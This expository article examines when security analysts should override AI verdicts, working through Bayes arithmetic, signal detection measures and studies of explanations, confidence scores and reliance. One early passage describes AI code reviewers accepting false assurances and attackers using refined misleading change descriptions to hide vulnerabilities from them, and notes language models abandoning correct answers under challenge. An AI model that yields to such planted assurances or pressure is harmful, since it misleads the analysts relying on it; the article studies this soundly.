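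Deepseek-chat could usually recognize a false assurance. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check the tool's claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During an audit, it seems to have responded to alarms by checking the code and to assurances by moving on. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial showed a similar pattern.

### Why agreement from a second AI is weak evidence

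This pattern makes such a model a poor second opinion in the cases where a SOC most needs one. Suppose a scanner wrongly clears the accountant's infected laptop, and an analyst asks a language model to review the case with the scanner's report attached. If the model accepts the report without checking it, its agreement adds almost no new evidence. But the analyst now seems to have two independent all-clears and may close the case with more confidence.

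A mistaken analyst could mislead the model in the same way by writing "the login came from our own VPN" in the case notes. This is an inference, because Liu and Gao tested notes from a tool, not statements from colleagues. They do cite research showing that language models tend to agree with their users and often abandon a correct answer when challenged.

An attacker could also supply the false assurance. Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. Cruder attempts sometimes backfired by making the reviewers suspicious.

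A model that objects to almost everything makes a poor reviewer. One model in the study, kimi-k2.6, was barely affected by false assurances, but it called 79% of functions vulnerable and correctly cleared only 22% of the repaired ones. In a SOC, a model like that would reopen most of the harmless alerts that analysts had closed.

Telling the model to be careful did not work reliably either. When Liu and Gao presented each assurance as a claim that still needed checking, detection of flaws under false assurances rose by 18 points, but the gain on new functions was much smaller and not statistically significant. Separating checking from judging worked better. The model first compared every claim with the code, then judged the function with a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not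 change its accuracy with true notes. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

A SOC could do something similar by having one AI system check each statement in a case file before another judges the case. But Liu and Gao's models had access to the code, which contained the answer. If an analyst has written that the accountant confirmed the login by phone, the model can't check this against the alert. It would need a record of the call and some way to verify that the person who answered was the accountant.

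## When does rejecting the AI's verdict improve the outcome?

Whether rejecting the AI's verdict helps, on average, depends on how likely the item is to be an attack and how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. With the error rates from Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who reject the AI's all-clears improve outcomes only if a missed attack is at least nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and those who reject its warnings do so only if a false alarm is more harmful than a missed attack. These thresholds are calculations from a single trial of professional analysts. The other evidence comes from a simulation, mathematical models and experiments mostly outside security.

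### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a probability p that an email is malicious. If she calls it harmless, her expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If she calls it malicious, her expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. She should therefore call it malicious when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

An analyst should treat an email as malicious when p, the probability that it is malicious, exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives an example in which a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who is 90% sure that an email is harmless should still treat it as malicious, so she can be right to override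 an all-clear that she thinks is probably correct.

The cost ratio is hard to estimate. The phishing trial's scoring implies a ratio of four, but in practice a missed phishing email may do no harm if nobody clicks the link, or it may start a breach like Target's. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response, so the same probability of an attack can justify deleting an email but not isolating a hospital server.

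### How each verdict changes the odds

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change p. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the number of attacks per harmless item. The analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among attacks than among harmless items.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, about the same share as in the trial's original sample, and the AI has 80% precision and 80% recall, as the agent did in the trial.

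| | AI flags it | AI clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Harmless | 24 | 856 | 880 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Before the AI gives its verdict, the probability p that an email is an attack is 12%. The AI flags 80% of attacks but only 2.7% of harmless emails, so a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 29 and raises p to 80%. It clears 20% of attacks and 97.3% of harmless emails, so an all-clear multiplies the odds by 0.21 and lowers p to 2.7%.

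The analyst's own judgment changes the odds again. In the trial, analysts who saw an all-clear still judged 54% of the attacks and 14% of the harmless emails malicious. They therefore rejected the all-clear 3.9 times as often for attacks as for harmless emails, which raises p from 2.7% to 9.8%. About nine in ten of the all-clears they rejected would have been correct. Rejecting them is just worthwhile if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, but not at the trial's own ratio of four, where p would have to exceed 20%.

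### Checking the emails that the AI cleared

The next table applies the trial's error rates to the 880 cleared emails. This is a new calculation, not a result that Bono reported. The figures for analysts who don't see the verdict come from the trial's control group.

| Who reviews the 880 emails | Attacks rescued | False alarms added | False alarms per attack rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 24 | 0 of 856 | – |
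| Analysts who see the all-clear | 13 | 120 | 9 |
| Analysts who don't see it | 20 | 300 | 15 |

The last column is also the break-even cost ratio. If a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm, review by informed analysts is better than no review. For uninformed analysts, the figure is 15. Compared with informed review, hiding the verdict catches seven more attacks but adds 180 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra attack. For a SOC that can choose between the two, informed review is therefore better at ratios between 9 and 26, and uninformed review is better above 26.

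These ratios don't include review time. Informed analysts in the trial spent an average of 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (Bono's table gives the unit as seconds, but nobody could have judged the queue of 25 emails in under a minute.) At that speed, 880 emails would take about 26 hours, or two hours for each attack caught. A SOC should count those hours as well as the false alarms.

The calculation assumes that analysts would catch an AI's real mistakes as often as they caught the trial's planted ones, and that they would behave the same way when attacks are rarer. One email in five was malicious in the trial, compared with one in 37 among the cleared emails here. Analysts may become less suspicious when they see so few attacks, which would reduce both rescues and false alarms. Only about 50 analysts in each group judged a false all-clear, so the true rescue rates could easily be ten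 percentage points higher or lower.

### Dismissing the AI's warnings

Informed analysts in the trial dismissed 12% of the attacks that the agent had flagged and 46% of its false alarms. In an example where the AI flagged 120 emails and 96 were attacks, analysts dismissing emails at those rates would reject about 12 attacks and 11 false alarms. A dismissed email would still be 51% likely to be an attack. The analysts in this example would have done better to accept every warning, although Bono presents it as good news that those in the trial didn't rubber-stamp the agent's warnings.

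Whether an analyst should dismiss a warning depends heavily on the AI's precision. With 80% precision and a cost ratio of ten, she should dismiss it only if her evidence is at least 40 times as common for harmless emails as for attacks. Local knowledge can be that strong, as when analysts knew that their customer sold drop tables. A general impression that an email looks fine is much weaker. But at the 0.01% base rate discussed earlier, only one warning in 223 is real, so she should dismiss a warning unless she has some further sign of an attack.

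Combining the flagged and cleared emails gives the totals for five ways of working:

| Workflow | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone, without AI | 21 | 311 |
| AI alone | 24 | 24 |
| Informed analysts review everything | 23 | 133 |
| Informed analysts review only the warnings (resolve-benign rule) | 36 | 13 |
| SOC accepts every warning, and informed analysts review only the all-clears | 11 | 144 |

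Having informed analysts review everything would catch only about one more attack than the AI alone and would add 109 false alarms. The resolve-benign rule would miss 12 more attacks than the AI alone, because analysts could dismiss true warnings but could not find attacks the AI had missed. If missed attacks are harmful enough, the analysts' judgment is more useful on the all-clears than on the warnings. Microsoft's product divides the work the opposite way. However, there are seven times as many all-clears to read, and somebody may need to open the flagged emails anyway to find out who clicked on them.

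### Worse judgment or a higher threshold?

An analyst may miss more attacks because she has become worse at recognizing them, or because she now wants more evidence before calling anything malicious. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each email seems more or less suspicious to her, and that attacks seem more suspicious on average than legitimate emails, though some legitimate emails seem more suspicious than some attacks. Her ability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for attacks and legitimate emails, measured in standard deviations. Her threshold, written c, is how suspicious an email must seem before she calls it malicious.

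Both can be calculated from two percentages. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas, where H is the share of attacks called malicious and F is the share of harmless emails called malicious:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. These are the results for emails that the agent cleared:

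| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who didn't see the all-clear | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Analysts who saw it | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |

The small difference in d′ could be due to chance, but the threshold rose by 0.77 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The all-clear therefore mainly changed the analysts' threshold rather than their ability.

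Benk and Miller found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people in the UK, who judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some of them received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. These participants needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, but their d′ and overall accuracy did not differ significantly from those of participants without AI. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed.

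Bayes' rule requires people to raise their threshold after an all-clear. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) show that the ideal gap between a person's thresholds after a warning and after an all-clear depends only on the aid's accuracy. In the experiments they review, people generally adjusted their thresholds too little for accurate aids and too much for worthless ones.

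The phishing analysts also seem to have adjusted too little. On the theory's logarithmic scale, the gap between their thresholds was less than a third of the ideal one. They missed nearly half of the attacks behind false all-clears, yet under the trial's scoring they would probably have earned more points by trusting the agent more. Doing so might not have protected a company better, because a real miss may cost it far more than four times as much as a false alarm.

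Even an analyst who used the AI's advice perfectly might add little to it. Meyer and Kuchar give an approximate formula for the best d′ that a person and an aid can reach together:

combined d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′² − 0.3 × person's d′ × aid's d′)

The AI in the example has a d′ of 2.76. Adding an analyst with a d′ of 1.34 can raise that to about 2.88 at best. The gain is larger when the two are equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. The combined figures assume that the analyst and the AI have independent information.

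### A simulation of full human review

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a SOC where three detection tools raise alerts and analysts have time to review only some of them. The system acts on every unreviewed alert. As the reviewed share rose from 12% to 100%, the false alarm rate fell from 0.126 to 0.007, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing every alert is not the best way to detect attacks.

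The fall in detection follows from the simulation's assumptions. The tools detect 98.4% of attacks, and the simulated analysts recognize 90% of the real attacks they review. Analysts can dismiss alerts but can't find attacks that the tools missed, so full review detects 0.984 × 0.90, or about 89%, of all attacks. Detection would fall whenever analysts recognized less than 100% of the real attacks they reviewed.

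Full review could still be worthwhile. In the simulation, where 2% of events are attacks, going from 12% review to full review would result in about 17 more missed attacks and about 1,170 fewer false alarms per 10,000 events. Full review is therefore better unless a missed attack is more than about 68 times as harmful as a false alarm.

In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, both rates change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed, so the total cost is lowest with either no review or full review, not at the intermediate share they suggest. An intermediate share could be best if analysts started with the most doubtful alerts, but the simulation picks alerts at random.

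The simulated analysts are probably also too good at dismissing false alarms. They wrongly confirm 5%, whereas informed analysts in the phishing trial wrongly confirmed 54%. The two groups recognized flagged attacks about equally well (90% and 88%).

### When the analyst and the AI make the same mistakes

The Bayes calculation above multiplied the AI's likelihood ratio by the analyst's, which is valid only if their mistakes are unrelated. But the analyst and the AI often look at the same evidence. Suppose a genuine-looking sender address should divide the odds of an attack by five. An analyst who counts it once herself and again through the AI's verdict divides the odds by 25. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, it can lead a person to make worse decisions with useful AI advice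 than without it.

A second opinion is also less valuable when the analyst and the AI share weaknesses, because attacks that fool the AI are then likely to fool the analyst too. The phishing trial couldn't measure the size of this effect because it used planted errors.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people are right when an AI is wrong, though not in cybersecurity. People recruited online and AI models answered the same 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, but only 36.7% of those that one of the models, Sonnet, got wrong. When people saw possible answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell to 20.6%. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove that seeing those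 answers caused the fall.

A serious weakness in the worked example is that nobody has measured how often analysts catch the attacks that a phishing agent really misses. If analysts caught these half as often as the planted ones, the break-even ratios for checking the agent's all-clears would double, to about 18 for informed analysts and 30 for uninformed ones.

A person may still be a better check on an AI than another AI. Shi and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two models. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found a similar difference when people and software identified objects in images. Their statistical method often got better results by combining a person and a machine than by combining two people or two machines, but the advantage could disappear when one of the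 two was much less accurate.

Knowing whose answer to use is difficult. In the study by Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew when to choose the panel over Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing between people and models. On average, even the best choice rule for each combination did slightly worse than using the better of the two for every case.

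Deciding when to reject an AI's verdict is harder when the AI's quality is uncertain. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a person who knows only that an AI is somewhat informative can still be sure of benefiting from it if human and AI errors tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the person can be sure of benefiting only if the AI is good enough and their own judgment is poor enough. In the forecasting and social science data that Byun and Wilder examined, human and AI errors tended to go in the same direction.

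### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

In experiments, rejecting the AI's verdict usually doesn't improve the outcome. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them outside security. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The phishing example has the same pattern. Informed analysts who reviewed everything did better than analysts alone, but worse than the AI alone unless a miss is more than about 75 times as harmful as a false alarm.

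Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, analysts should add most on the kinds of alert they already judge better than the system does.

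The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those tasks may have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

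A study that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can't show whether the AI would have done as well alone. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts judged emails or network traffic, first alone and then with a language model, though some of the email group used the model first. With the model, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer network intrusions. But each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with the model and the same number without it, and everyone in the traffic group worked alone first, so practice may explain part of that group's improvement.

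Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which people found out the correct answer after each decision. In those conditions, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the other conditions they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no experiment had randomly assigned feedback. If feedback does help, most SOC analysts will miss the benefit because they seldom find out whether their decisions were correct.

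## Do explanations and confidence scores lead to better overrides?

Explanations and confidence scores may lead to better overrides, but the evidence from security is thin. In two small experiments, people judged security alerts more accurately with some displays than with others. Neither experiment counted good and bad overrides separately, and most of the 37 participants were not professional analysts. Research outside security suggests that written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Analysts at one university SOC wanted evidence they could check quickly, but nobody measured whether it improved their decisions.

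### More agreement is not better judgment

A good display makes analysts reject incorrect advice more often and correct advice less often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a similar standard, which requires people to distinguish the two and act accordingly.

Invented figures show why other measures can mislead. Suppose an AI system judges 100 alerts and is right about 80 of them.

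| | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Useful explanation | 66 | 6 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement with the AI from 70 alerts to 88. It also raises the number of correct decisions, because the AI is usually right. But analysts catch only 4 of the AI's 20 mistakes, down from 10, and if the uncaught mistakes are missed attacks, the SOC may be worse off. Higher scores on a trust questionnaire are even weaker evidence of better overrides, since people can report more trust without changing their decisions.

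### When explanations persuade too well

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions that a language model had explained. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and people's accuracy barely changed. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning also made people follow wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting had no significant effect.

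The effort of checking may explain part of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An analyst can check a highlighted web address for a misspelling in seconds. To check a written argument that a login is normal for the accountant, she would have to pull the accountant's login history, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

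Explanations also take time to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people took 1.9 times as long to reconsider a decision when the AI highlighted important features as when it gave no explanation, and 4.0 times as long when it described those features in text.

Busy analysts may ignore explanations. In *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues cite a study of an explanation tool that analysts hardly used and that did not improve their accuracy. Ndichu and colleagues report that explanations often don't use the concepts analysts work with, and that SOCs struggle to fit the explanations into existing tools.

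No group in Microsoft's phishing trial saw verdicts without explanations, so the trial can't show whether the explanations made the false all-clears more convincing.

### Four ways to explain an alert

The most direct comparison in security comes from Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

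- The confidence display used bars and colors to show how likely the AI thought a threat was.
- The written explanation gave reasons in two or three sentences.
- The counterfactual described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying out other values.
- The hybrid showed a confidence bar, with a written explanation that participants could open.

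| | Confidence | Written | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions reversed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the hybrid and counterfactual styles than with the other two. The difference in accuracy between these two could be due to chance, but the hybrid was less tiring to use.

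Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but the score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. It measures how much people trusted the AI, not whether that trust was justified.

The reversals have a similar problem. Rajhans describes the hybrid's 23% as "justified" but counts every case in which someone changed their judgment after reading the explanation, including changes from right to wrong. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many reversals helped, if we assume that first judgments were equally accurate with all four styles. At most 77% of first judgments can have been right, because participants using the confidence display ended at 65% after reversing only 12% of their decisions. Hybrid users ended at 82%, so their helpful reversals must have outnumbered the harmful ones by at least five per 100 decisions. Up to nine of the 23 reversals could still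 have been harmful.

The hybrid therefore probably helped on balance, unless its alerts happened to be easier. But Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or give separate accuracy figures for analysts and students, and the study had no condition without explanations. Rajhans notes that novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically, which fits the findings from outside security.

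### What a confidence score is worth

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. If a tool gives a group of alerts a 5% chance of being malicious, 5% of them should be attacks. Suppose a tool gives 500 alerts that score, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

| | Attacks among the 500 | Cost of closing all | Cost of escalating all |
|---|---|---|---|
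| Score is right (5%) | 25 | 250 | 475 |
| True share is 15% | 75 | 750 | 425 |

This cost ratio implies a 9% threshold, so an analyst would be right to close these alerts if the score were calibrated, but wrong to close them if the true share were 15%. She can't tell from the screen which is the case.

Developers can correct such scores by checking how often past alerts with similar scores turned out to be attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for two detection models, fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of one and a rising step-shaped curve to those of the other. Correction makes the percentages more accurate, but it leaves the alerts in almost the same order, so the tool gets little or no better at separating attacks from harmless activity. It also requires knowing which past alerts were attacks. A correction learned where attacks are common will produce scores that are too high in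 a SOC where they are rare.

Chowdhury and Tanvir then compared three "interfaces" on a public set of network records:

| Rule for escalating an alert | Logistic regression: missed attacks | False alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score of 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncorrected score of 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
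| Corrected score of 9.1% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

They conclude that tying confidence to the costs of errors greatly reduces missed attacks. However, no person saw any of these interfaces. The simulated analysts were the rules in the first column, and any rule that escalates at 9% instead of 50% will usually miss fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. The threshold and the correction also changed together, so the comparison can't show how much the correction contributed.

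The third interface also had a safety rule to escalate any alert with a corrected score between 45% and 55%, because the model's prediction was uncertain. The rule had no effect, because scores in that range were already above the 9.1% threshold for escalation. Chowdhury and Tanvir planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but had not run it.

Some evidence comes from people outside security. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on an AI system more appropriately when they saw how confident it was, but they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

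### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

Flagging a finding can sway people more than the score behind the flag. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible problems in X-rays of dogs. An AI system scored each problem and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the problems that scored 55–59%, but 48% of those that scored 60–65%. The scores were nearly the same, so most of the jump probably came from the triangle.

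One alternative is for the AI to flag features of a case without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended an action, participants called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When it only flagged features, their decisions remained unbiased, as they were without AI. Ignoring the AI did no harm here because its advice was bad, but an analyst who ignored a correct flag in the same way could miss an attack.

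In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that showed evidence about security alerts without making a recommendation. It selected the data likely to be relevant and displayed the evidence for and against each type of attack. The 13 participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts with all the data and four with only the assistant's selection. Accuracy rose from 65% with all the data to 87% with the selection, and the average time per alert fell from 187 seconds to 142. On the alerts chosen as likely false positives, seven of the 13 participants answered correctly with the selection, compared with none with all the data.

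Reported trust was slightly lower with the selection (4.95 against 5.23) even though accuracy was much higher, which shows why a trust score is a poor substitute for counting correct decisions.

No group in the experiment saw a verdict, so Singh and colleagues can't show that evidence works better than a verdict. Participants may have improved mainly because they had less irrelevant data to read. When they could switch between the selection and the full data, their accuracy fell back to 65%, although they always did this part last and may have been tired.

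### What analysts kept and what they cut

The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC drafted reports after looking up addresses, devices and their owners in the systems analysts normally search by hand. Analysts kept all or part of the draft's content in 91% of the 108 final reports, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases and kept its recommendation in 69%.

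At first, analysts also distrusted the assistant's lookup results, which were correct but presented as text. One analyst repeated every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. Analysts could check a result at a glance because the language model could not invent screenshots as it could text. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets, and in the last four weeks they used the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

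A screenshot shows what a lookup returned, but not whether the lookup was relevant. In one alert, the background notes linked to a known malware sample. The assistant looked up the sample and reported it as if it had been found on the computer under investigation. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine but misleading. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

Analysts deleted the recommended action from 34 reports and never added a stronger one. Often they had information the assistant lacked. Its assessments of 15 alerts were uncertain because they involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, but analysts knew that students on the network commonly used it. In 12 tickets, they added details that the assistant had failed to find, such as who was using a device.

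Analysts also deleted the assistant's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports before closing the tickets as benign. Local knowledge may have justified this, but anyone who reads those reports later will see a firmer conclusion than the assistant reached. The study shows what made analysts willing to use the assistant, but it doesn't show whether they overrode it well.

The assistant probably saved time. One of its three main users closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. Another took a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their estimate of 10 to 20 minutes. The third user's times showed no clear saving.

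### What a summary leaves out

An analyst can question a statement in an AI's report but may not notice a missing fact. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google with 18 security analysts and 50 past incidents. Fifteen of the analysts read the full record of an incident and then compared a summary by a colleague with one by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model.

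They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found that the AI had left out important details in 35% of comparisons and made factual errors in 42%. Omissions were most common for malware incidents, at 62%. One AI summary did not mention that investigators had found no evidence that anyone had used an exposed key. Another implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. An analyst who read only that summary might have closed the case too soon.

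Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and people leave things out too. In 41% of comparisons, the analysts said the AI summary covered the record better than the human one. But they could spot omissions in either summary because they had the full record open. Analysts who read a summary instead of the record can't check for omissions this way.

Drafts that analysts had corrected did much better. Two other analysts preferred them to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. One analyst saw a drawback in handing over the writing, because writing "forces me to zoom out of the details" and check that no lead was missed.

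### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's verdict sways analysts, a SOC could hide it until they have recorded their own. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with the veterinary radiologists. Eight recorded their findings before seeing the AI's output, and 11 saw it from the start. On the problems that experts agree about most, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences suggest that judging first made people less willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

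Judging first added no measurable time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who judged first changed their answer on only 5% of the findings where they disagreed with the AI, so they got little use out of the AI.

Committing to an answer may make people defend it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they had been more confident in their own, even after the researchers accounted for whose answer was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until a professional has recorded an estimate, but leaves open whether doing so would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or reinforce a wrong first guess.

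Results for similar techniques, which make people think before they accept advice, are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites work in which they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such techniques failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating.

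A SOC could instead ask a second analyst to settle disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AI advice*, using existing data from 10 experiments in areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. This method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than giving one person the AI's advice. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it 34% of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

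The tiebreakers were worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. They rejected wrong AI answers in 47% of disagreements, while people who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. The method performed better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

The error rates from Microsoft's phishing trial give a rough idea of what this would mean for a SOC. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, analysts working without the verdict would disagree with the AI on about 349, and a second analyst would have to read them all. The SOC would miss about 11 attacks and raise about 122 false alarms, compared with 23 and 133 if analysts saw the verdict while reviewing every email. This assumes that the two analysts make unrelated mistakes. If the same emails fool both, the SOC would miss more attacks and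 raise more false alarms.

If a team accepted every warning and had analysts who can see the verdict check only the all-clears, it would also miss about 11 attacks. It would have 22 more false alarms but need only 880 reviews instead of 1,349.

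## How can a team tell whether its overrides were right?

A team can tell only by finding out which alerts were attacks, which includes checking some of the alerts it closed as harmless. Few SOCs collect that information. The best measures of good and bad overrides come from experiments outside security, and a large study of overrides in real work comes from a bail court.

### Two teams with the same override rate

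Suppose an AI system judges 1,000 alerts for each of two teams and is right about 900 of them. Each team overrides 100 verdicts.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overridden (of 100) | 80 | 10 |
| Right verdicts overridden (of 900) | 20 | 90 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 960 | 820 |

Both teams have an override rate of 10%. Each would have made 900 correct decisions by accepting every verdict, so Team A's overrides added 60 correct decisions and Team B's removed 80. Team B would have done just as well by rejecting 100 verdicts at random.

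Override and agreement rates are popular because a team can calculate them without knowing which alerts were attacks. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither rate distinguishes Team A from Team B.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that can. A person first judges a case alone, then sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. The measures use only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

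- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Here are invented results for an analyst who judged 200 alerts this way.

| Analyst's first judgment | AI's verdict | Alerts | Right in the end |
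|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 10 of 40, or 25%, and her relative self-reliance is 15 of 20, or 75%. She rejects most of the AI's bad advice, but she also rejects most of its good advice.

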